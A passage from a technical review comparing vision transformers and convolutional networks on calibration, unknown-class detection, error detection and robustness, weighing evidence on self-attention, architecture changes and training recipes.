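Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their six networks, choosing T on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and testing on the rest. The ECE of ConvNeXt-B fell from 9.4% to 1.6%, and that of ViT-B/16 from 3.8% to 2.1%. ViT's advantage of 5.6 points thus became a 0.5-point advantage for ConvNeXt. Adjusting a single parameter removed most of the original difference, and the remaining difference is too small to matter much in choosing between the two networks.

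Temperature scaling barely changed Swin's calibration, and Hekler and colleagues suggest that something in its design may be the reason. Another possibility is that the Swin model they tested was overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, so no single temperature could help much. They tested only one Swin checkpoint, so their results can't show whether the cause is the design or the training.

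A comparison on brain scans gives a similar result for ViT and a ConvNeXt. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), the networks were trained with label smoothing and were underconfident on the validation scans, with best temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of ViT-L/16 from 6.2% to 3.1% and that of ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny from 5.8% to 3.5%. Scaling also reversed the order of the two networks here, but the gap was 0.4 points both before and after, which means little on a test set of 1,600 scans.

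The same study shows how temperature scaling can go wrong. The networks labelled 98% to 99% of the validation scans correctly, so the temperatures chosen on those scans greatly raised the networks' confidence. On the harder test scans, the ECE usually improved, but the Brier score stayed the same or became slightly worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues studied correction on a much larger scale, training 420 models for eight tasks, with images ranging from animal photographs to mammograms. They used five training methods, including label smoothing. Before correction, the training method mattered a lot. On two sets of natural photographs with a shift between training and test images, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities, halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. After correction, none of the special methods was consistently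 better than ordinary training.

If such training choices cause part of the difference between the families, correction should remove that part. The study doesn't test this directly, because its main results average over six architectures, only one of them a transformer. It does find that pretrained networks stay better calibrated after correction. A pretrained ViT-B was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size doesn't explain the advantage.

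Temperature scaling is less reliable under distribution shift. The temperature is fitted on ordinary images, and the best value for unfamiliar ones may be quite different. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Both networks had been underconfident, which limited their calibration error when accuracy fell, and the correction removed that underconfidence. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which became more overconfident under shift, still benefited from temperature scaling. EVA is a transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so architecture family doesn't explain the difference.

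Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for choosing T. They assigned each texture picture a target that gave every class equal probability. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary images worked well. This improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, but sometimes worsened it on ordinary images.

The most consistent recent difference between the families is on medical images, where convolutional networks do better. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four datasets: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. Hekler and colleagues suggest that filters for edges and textures carry over well to standardised medical images, while dividing the image into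 patches may suit them less. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the convolutional networks' higher accuracy might explain some of their better calibration. Temperature scaling and similar methods worked less well on three of these datasets than on ImageNet, so users can't count on them to remove the difference.

### Pictures from unknown classes

A classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes even when the picture shows something else. Its probabilities may still indicate this, for example by spreading over many classes. Researchers test this with ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures of objects from none of these classes. They mix these with 10,000 pictures from known classes, compute an uncertainty score for each picture, and check how well the score separates the two groups.

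One common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unknown picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

In Pinto and colleagues' tests, ViT-L/16 reaches 90.6% and ConvNeXt-XL 90.0%. With only 2,000 unknown pictures, that difference could easily be chance. At the base size, ConvNeXt reaches 85.7%, Swin 83.7% and ViT 79.9%, which is slightly below the largest BiT's 80.1%. So transformers have no general advantage here either.

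The other common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If the aim is to flag unknown pictures, precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown pictures that get flagged. Precision depends on the ratio of unknown to known pictures in the test. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the unknown pictures and 20% of the known ones. With 2,000 unknown and 10,000 known pictures, it flags 1,600 unknown and 2,000 known ones, for a precision of 44%. With 10,000 of each, the same detector flags 8,000 unknown and 2,000 known ones, for a precision of 80%.

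The result also changes if one treats the known pictures as the positive class, meaning the class to be found. The table gives the percentages that Pinto and colleagues report for the smallest BiT and the two best networks, along with what guessing would achieve.

| Measure | BiT-R50x1 | ViT-L/16 | ConvNeXt-XL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 65.2 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| AUPR, known pictures positive | 90.2 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 83.3 |
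| AUPR, unknown pictures positive | 23.3 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 16.7 |
| AUPR, unknown pictures positive, equal numbers | 60.1 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 50.0 |

The ResNet beats guessing by slightly less than 7 points whether known or unknown pictures are the positive class. Yet it looks almost as good as ViT-L/16 when known pictures are the positive class, and very poor when unknown pictures are. Which of the two best networks is ahead also depends on the choice of positive class.

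AUROC doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive or on how many pictures there are of each kind. Pinto and colleagues recommend it unless one kind of mistake matters more than the other, and their advice seems right for comparing families of networks. AUPR can be more informative for someone who knows how rare unknown pictures will be in use and wants to know how many false alarms to expect, but then unknown pictures should be equally rare in the test set.

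Two features of ImageNet-O complicate the comparison. Its makers selected pictures that a ResNet-50 had labelled confidently, which puts BiT at a disadvantage, much as ImageNet-A does. They also took the pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has probably learned something about these "unknown" classes. Without that pretraining, ConvNeXt-B reaches only 62.6% and Swin-B 64.0%. Pinto and colleagues used a slightly different uncertainty score for these two results, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 20 points or more. High scores on ImageNet-O may therefore be poor evidence that a network can detect objects missing from all of its training data.

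### Errors among the known classes

Most pictures in everyday use belong to a known class, so the practical problem is finding the ones a network has labelled incorrectly. If most of the errors are among the network's least confident answers, a person can remove most of them by checking only those few answers.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well this works. Take ten images, two of which the network has mislabelled. If a person checks them in random order, the expected number of remaining errors falls in a straight line from two to zero, and the area under that line is 10. If both errors come first, the area is only 2. Now suppose the errors are the first and fourth images in order of uncertainty. The area is then 4, and

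PRR = (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75

When answers are sorted from least to most confident, a PRR of 1 means that all the errors come first, 0 means that the order is no better than random, and −1 means that all the errors come last. A PRR of 0.75 means that in 87.5% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the lower confidence. Pinto and colleagues prefer PRR to simpler measures because those tend to give the more accurate network a better score.

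On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the reported error-detection scores are 76.0% for ViT-L/16, 74.4% for ConvNeXt-XL, 74.2% for ViT-B/16, 73.4% for ConvNeXt-B and 72.0% for Swin-B. At the base size, ViT is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt and Swin slightly behind, as with calibration on the same images. The differences are small in practice, since a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one in about 88% of pairs for ViT-L/16 and 86% for Swin-B. The order is much the same on ImageNet-V2, and changing the preprocessing hardly affects any of the three designs on either set.

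The results on ImageNet-R are far less stable. With the common preprocessing, Swin-L has a PRR of +36.5%, the only positive value among the 13 networks. With its recommended preprocessing, its PRR is −25.4%, although its accuracy changes by only 0.2 points and its calibration error by even less. Some values for ImageNet-A are just as unstable, with Swin-L going from +56.5% to −10.8% and ViT-B/16 from +11.5% to +49.5%, so PRR rankings based on these two sets are very unreliable.

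Pinto and colleagues take the negative PRR values on ImageNet-R to mean that several networks are more confident when they are wrong, even though their calibration errors are low. That combination is hard to achieve. Suppose a network had a confidence of 80% in half of its answers and 45% in the other half. For most of the errors to be among the confident answers, that half would have to be right less often than the other, and the ECE would then be at least 17.5%. ConvNeXt-B has an ECE of 2.6% on ImageNet-R and a PRR of −39.9%. Both figures can be correct only if nearly all its confidences are close to its accuracy of 62%, which would be strange for pictures that range from detailed paintings to simple cartoons. It seems more likely that the ratio was computed incorrectly for this set. Until someone repeats the measurement, neither Swin-L's positive value nor the others' negative ones should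 count for or against either family.

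## How much of the difference is due to self-attention

The usual argument for crediting self-attention with a transformer's robustness has five steps:

1. Self-attention lets every patch draw on the whole image from the first layer.
2. The network therefore learns features that combine distant parts of the picture.
3. Such features let it recognise an object by its overall shape.
4. It therefore depends less on texture and other local cues.
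5. It keeps more of its accuracy when those cues change, as they do in a sketch.

The evidence is good for the first two claims and gets weaker further down the list.

### What a view of the whole image changes

Only some attention heads in a ViT's lowest layers draw on the whole image, but Raghu and colleagues found that all heads in the highest layers do. They also compared the output of the first layer's heads with a ResNet's early features. The output of the most local heads resembled those features, and the resemblance fell steadily as heads drew on more distant patches. Drawing on distant patches therefore leads to different features, but a measure of resemblance can't show whether those features represent shape.

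Attending to the whole image in the early layers isn't always an advantage. Raghu and colleagues found that when large ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, their lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate than those pretrained on a much larger dataset. They conclude that local information in the early layers is probably important for good performance. Convolutional networks use local information in these layers by design.

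The best evidence on shape comes from Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. DINOv2 needed distant patches to recognise whole shapes, while the supervised ViT-B/16 depended on them much less. Whether a transformer uses distant patches to recognise shape therefore seems to depend on its training.

The claim about texture has weaker support. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt lost about the same amount of accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture away. Swin's results also weaken the argument as a whole. Swin-B was within about two points of the larger ViT-L/16 on both renditions and sketches, even though Swin restricts attention to small windows. If robustness came from the view of the whole image, Swin should be clearly less robust than ViT. A preference for shape, as measured with cue-conflict images, is also a poor predictor of robustness.

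Self-attention's wide view of the image could even make a network depend more on the background, because a patch on a cow's ear can take information from the meadow as easily as from the cow's legs. This fits the masking experiment of Ghiasi and colleagues, in which transformers made better use of the background alone than older convolutional networks did. A network with self-attention still has to learn from the training images which parts of the picture are worth using.

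### Smoothing and sharpening

Park and Kim (2022) proposed a different mechanism in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* They found that self-attention tends to smooth a network's features, while convolution tends to sharpen them.

A small example shows why. Suppose a feature has the value 10 at one position and 14 at the next. Self-attention takes weighted averages with positive weights that add up to one. If each position gives 75% of the weight to itself and 25% to its neighbour, the new values are 11 and 13, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 2. A convolutional filter can also have negative weights. One that doubles the value at a position and subtracts the neighbour's gives 6 and 18, so the difference grows to 12. (A real attention layer also transforms the values before and after averaging, so smoothing is a tendency and not a rule.)

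Camera noise consists largely of fine detail, or high frequencies, so a network that smooths its features might be less sensitive to it. Park and Kim found that a ViT was more robust to high-frequency noise than a ResNet, which could help explain why transformers do best, relative to convolutional networks, on corrupted images. They also attribute the benefits of self-attention mainly to its weights depending on the image, not to its long range. If they are right, it is a mistake to base the usual argument on long range.

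It is less clear that ignoring fine detail makes a network robust in general. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. It removed either the fine detail or the coarse structure from ImageNet photographs and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. Across the 48 networks, accuracy on coarse structure had no meaningful correlation with most kinds of robustness, except robustness to adversarial attacks. Networks that could make some use of fine detail tended to do better on corrupted images, renditions and sketches, although the benefit levelled off and even the best of them recognised only about 9% of the images from fine detail alone.

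These correlations make it doubtful that a network becomes robust simply by relying less on fine detail. But they are correlations among networks with one architecture, so they don't rule out that smoothing helps transformers. Among the networks without adversarial training, using coarse structure was also moderately correlated with robustness.

### The digit-and-object test

In the test mentioned earlier, Pinto and colleagues joined digits to photographs to check whether access to the whole image makes a network use more of it. In their example, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, and the network has to tell the two combinations apart.

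Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 13 networks on such pictures for three passes through the data. All 13 then classified new pictures of the same kind with 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced either the digit or the photograph with a randomly chosen one. If a network uses only the digit, its accuracy should fall to about 50%, or chance, when the digit is random and stay at 100% when the photograph is random.

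| Networks | Accuracy with random digit (%) | Accuracy with random photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT (six) | 48.1–48.5 | 99.9–100 |
| ConvNeXt (three) | 48.2–48.8 | 99.7–99.9 |
| Swin (two) | 48.7–48.8 | 99.6–99.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 | 99.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.8 | 95.7 |

Twelve of the 13 networks based their decisions almost entirely on the digit. Their scores with a random digit were nearly identical, probably because Pinto and colleagues used the same random pairings for all of them.

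ViT-L/16 is a mild exception, as it probably used the photographs a little. If it decided by the photograph in some share of cases and by the digit in the rest, it would get half of the first group wrong when the photograph was random, so its error rate of 4.3% implies a share of about 9%. When the digit was random, it would get all of that group right instead of half, so its lead of 4.4 points over the other networks' average also implies about 9%. But ViT-B/16 has the same kind of attention and didn't use the photographs, so self-attention alone can't be the reason. With one result per network, it's also unclear whether fine-tuning ViT-L/16 again would give the same 9%.

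Pinto and colleagues also examined which parts of the image ViT-B/16 attended to. The first layer had no particular focus, and attention to the digit increased over the later layers. The network thus had access to the photograph throughout and learned to attend mainly to the digit.

This is good evidence against the idea that self-attention makes a network combine all the available information, but weaker evidence about texture and shape. A handwritten zero is itself a shape, so even a strong preference for shape would not favor the photograph over the digit. The digit also predicted the class perfectly during training, so a network that used it could improve little by also using the photograph. Grass is a less reliable cue for cows, since some cows stand on beaches, and self-attention might help a network learn from those exceptions. A version of the test in which the digit is right 95%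 of the time, as the landscape is in Waterbirds, would be closer to that situation.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Another way to judge the importance of self-attention is to give a convolutional network everything else that a transformer has. Liu and colleagues did this when they designed ConvNeXt. They modified ResNet-50 step by step, keeping the amount of computation close to that of Swin-T, the smallest Swin transformer, which reaches 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

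| Change, added to all earlier ones | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe | 76.1 |
| Newer training recipe | 78.8 |
| More of the layers in the third of the four stages | 79.4 |
| First layer cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels | 79.5 |
| Depth-wise filters, with more channels | 80.5 |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6 |
| Depth-wise filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9 |
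| Filters of 7 by 7 positions instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6 |
| GELU activation function instead of ReLU | 80.6 |
| One activation per block | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0 |

Several of these changes imitate part of what self-attention does. Depth-wise filters process each channel separately and other layers mix the channels, roughly as in a transformer. The 7 by 7 filters cover as many positions as one of Swin's attention windows. The main feature of self-attention that the final network still lacks is weights that depend on the image.

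The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and the design changes for the other 3.2. The contribution of a single change is harder to measure because it depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, moving the depth-wise filters lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, but Liu and colleagues moved them to prepare for the larger filters, which then raise it by 0.7.

The table shows how a convolutional network can match Swin's accuracy without self-attention, but it doesn't explain ConvNeXt's robustness, because all the accuracies are for ordinary photographs. Pinto and colleagues suspected that the GELU activation and layer normalisation might contribute to that robustness. In the table, GELU added nothing to accuracy and layer normalisation added 0.1 points, but either could still affect robustness.

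### Convolutional networks designed for robustness

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang and colleagues made similar changes and measured robustness directly. Two of them had also worked on the earlier study with Bai and colleagues, who attributed the transformer's robustness to its architecture, but Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

All the networks were trained with the same DeiT recipe, so the recipe can't explain the differences between them. If anything, it favours DeiT-S, the transformer it comes from. Four versions of ResNet were built with depth-wise filters, each needing about as much computation as DeiT-S, and then changed one part at a time. The table shows results for one of them, whose blocks are widest in the middle.

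| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | Corruption error (lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Depth-wise ResNet | 80.0 | 10.8 | 47.7 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| With 4-pixel patches | 80.2 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 41.5 | 29.8 |
| With 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 14.8 | 45.4 | 44.0 | 31.8 |
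| With 16-pixel patches | 77.9 | 17.2 | 42.5 | 44.9 | 32.4 |
| With one activation per block, no patches | 80.7 | 12.3 | 46.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 |

The depth-wise ResNet matches DeiT-S on renditions and sketches, but DeiT-S keeps a clear lead on stylised and corrupted images. The ResNet does better than DeiT-S on all four tests once its first layers are replaced with one that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as in DeiT-S. Its lead in corruption error is only 0.3.

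Its accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by 2.1 points, so its higher robustness isn't a side effect of being a better classifier. With 16-pixel patches, the other three versions also lose 1.2 to 1.8 points on ordinary photographs and gain on every robustness test.

Patch size matters a great deal. Patches of 4 pixels, the size in ConvNeXt and Swin, make little difference and slightly increase the corruption error in three of the four versions, so the patch-like first layer is unlikely to explain ConvNeXt's robustness. Larger patches help only up to a point. Pinto and colleagues left out ViTs with 32-pixel patches because they always did worse than those with 16-pixel patches.

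Wang and colleagues don't establish why large patches help. The patches may help by removing fine detail at the start. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, and the first stage of these networks has only 96 channels, so the first layer probably can't keep everything. Large patches may also help by widening the view of the early layers. With 16-pixel patches, the first 3 by 3 filter covers 48 by 48 pixels, while the first such filter in an ordinary ResNet covers 19 by 19. If the wide view is what helps, the usual argument for self-attention is partly right, though a convolutional network can get the same benefit more simply.

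Wang and colleagues also tried larger filters, from 5 by 5 up to 13 by 13, and found that robustness generally increased with size, with smaller gains at the top of the range. Because the filters are depth-wise, going from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 usually added only 0.3 billion operations to networks that need fewer than 5 billion.

Removing activations could help or hurt a lot. Each block has three, and keeping only the right one improved most of the results, while keeping the wrong one could lower ordinary accuracy by more than 10 points. In all four versions, the best one to keep seems to be the one after the layer with the most channels, which is also where a transformer block has its activation.

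The best combination of these changes, which Wang and colleagues call Robust-ResNet, compares with DeiT-S as follows:

| Network | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | Corruption error (lower is better) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Robust-ResNet | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

Wang and colleagues compared many designs on these same tests, so part of the winning design's lead may be due to selection. Selection could easily explain a lead of 0.5 in corruption error. It less plausibly explains leads of about 4 points on two sets with 30,000 and 50,000 images, especially since the patches and the larger filters helped in all four versions.

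The results show that a network of this size doesn't need self-attention to be as robust as DeiT-S. Self-attention may still contribute to DeiT-S's own robustness, because two designs can become robust for different reasons. The study also didn't do a similar search for a more robust version of DeiT-S, so a redesigned transformer might again be the more robust of the two.

### How much the training recipe explains

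Training can change a network's behaviour a great deal even when its architecture stays the same. Among the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper studied, shape bias ranges from 0.13 or lower to 0.81 or higher. The network with a shape bias of 0.81 was trained on stylised images. Extreme cases differ more than averages do, but the average gap that Hesse and colleagues found between the families is only 0.03, small enough that a modest difference in training could produce it.

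Training doesn't explain all of the difference, though. In Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test, EfficientNet and ConvMixer stayed fragile, although both were published checkpoints trained with their own well-developed recipes.

ConvMixer cuts the image into patches and uses large depth-wise filters, two of the changes that made networks more robust in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Yet it does worse on the shuffled images than a well-trained ResNet-50, which has neither. This suggests that patches and large filters don't protect a network against every kind of change. It doesn't contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested networks on corrupted images and sketches and used different training recipes. Burgert and colleagues say that the contributions of design and training still need systematic study.

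Hesse and colleagues report a suspiciously large loss of robustness from the training recipes of Wightman and colleagues. They compared 19 networks with versions trained using three of these recipes, A1, A2 and A3. In the table, the columns for corrupted images, other domains and adversarial attacks show the share of ordinary accuracy that the networks kept. AutoAttack is a stronger set of adversarial attacks.

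| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Corrupted images | Other domains | Adversarial attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1, 600 passes | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| A2, 300 passes | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A3, 100 passes | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

If these numbers are right, the training recipe matters far more than whether the network is a transformer or convolutional. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the improved training fits the networks too closely to the training images. Training length can't be the main reason for the drops, because the A3 recipe has the largest ones and takes only 100 passes over the training images, about as many as the original ResNet recipe.

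The figures of 0.04 to 0.06 for corrupted images are probably wrong and shouldn't count as evidence about recipes, because they don't agree with other measurements. Gavrikov and Keuper report that a ResNet-50 classifies 41.0% of corrupted images correctly when trained with A3 and 41.1% when trained with the original recipe. The A3 network therefore keeps about 53% of its ordinary accuracy, not 4%. Gavrikov and Keuper included 19 kinds of corruption, and other studies often use 15, but that can't explain a difference this large.

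This also casts doubt on the drop from 0.52 to about 0.3 on other domains. That score is a geometric mean over five image sets, and the A3 network of Gavrikov and Keuper stays close to the original network on two of them, renditions and sketches. If accuracy on those two didn't change, accuracy on the other three (stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes) would have to fall to about a third of its usual level to bring the score down from 0.52 to 0.27. Some loss there is plausible, because A3 lowers shape bias in both studies, but a loss of two-thirds would be surprising.

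The gain against adversarial attacks is doubtful too, since almost none of it remains under AutoAttack. Three unusual results for the same networks suggest a problem with the checkpoints or with how the benchmark runs them. The comparison with Gavrikov and Keuper covers only ResNet-50 and the shortest recipe, so a real loss of robustness under A1 or A2 is still possible. But this evidence is too weak to show that long modern recipes make networks less robust.

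Other results suggest that a newer training recipe helps a little. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with the DeiT recipe, reaches 39.2% on renditions and 27.7% on sketches, compared with 36.2% and 24.1% for Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50, trained with the original recipe. These gains of 3 to 4 points are approximate because the two studies may have prepared their images differently.

### How far the causes can be separated

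For renditions, one can put rough sizes on the main influences by combining these results with the effect of pretraining:

| Change | Gain on ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50: original recipe → DeiT recipe | 3.0 |
| DeiT recipe: ResNet-50 → DeiT-S | 2.7 |
| DeiT recipe: ResNet-50 → Robust-ResNet | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B: adding ImageNet-21k pretraining | 10.7 and 12.6 |

The gains come from networks of different sizes, so they can't be added up. But the 2.7-point advantage of DeiT-S over ResNet-50 is small compared with the gain from more data, and changes to a convolutional network can produce a larger gain than 2.7 points. Self-attention can be responsible for only part of the DeiT-S advantage, since DeiT-S also has large patches, fewer activations and different normalisation. The proportions would be different for corrupted images, where the advantage of DeiT-S is larger.

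A study can separate the effects of recipe and architecture fairly easily by training several networks with the same recipe, as Wang and colleagues did. Separating the effect of self-attention from that of the rest of the transformer is much harder. ConvNeXt and Swin are the closest to a matched pair, because they have the same patch and window sizes and the same arrangement of stages. ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than Swin-B on renditions and sketches, with and without pretraining, which suggests that replacing windowed attention with filters reduces robustness only slightly, if at all. But the two designs also differ in block layout and normalisation, so a disadvantage elsewhere in Swin could hide a benefit of self-attention.

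A cleaner experiment would keep one network fixed and change only the operation that combines information from different positions. Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways, its range and its image-dependent weights, so the experiment needs four versions:

| | Nearby patches only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for every image | depth-wise convolution | learned weights for every pair of positions |
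| Weights computed from each image | self-attention in windows | ordinary self-attention |

All four versions would have the same patches, activations, normalisation and number of layers. If the view of the whole image makes networks robust, both versions in the right-hand column should be more robust. If image-dependent weights are responsible, as Park and Kim's results suggest, both versions in the bottom row should be more robust. If all four are about equally robust, the parts they share are responsible.

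Researchers should train each version with at least two recipes, one developed for convolutional networks and one for transformers, and with several random seeds. Three seeds would make 24 training runs. They should then compare the versions at similar ImageNet accuracy and choose any remaining settings using images outside the robustness tests. They should also repeat the experiment with a large pretraining dataset, because large ViTs seem to need one to learn local attention. Results from small-scale training might not apply to the networks people use.
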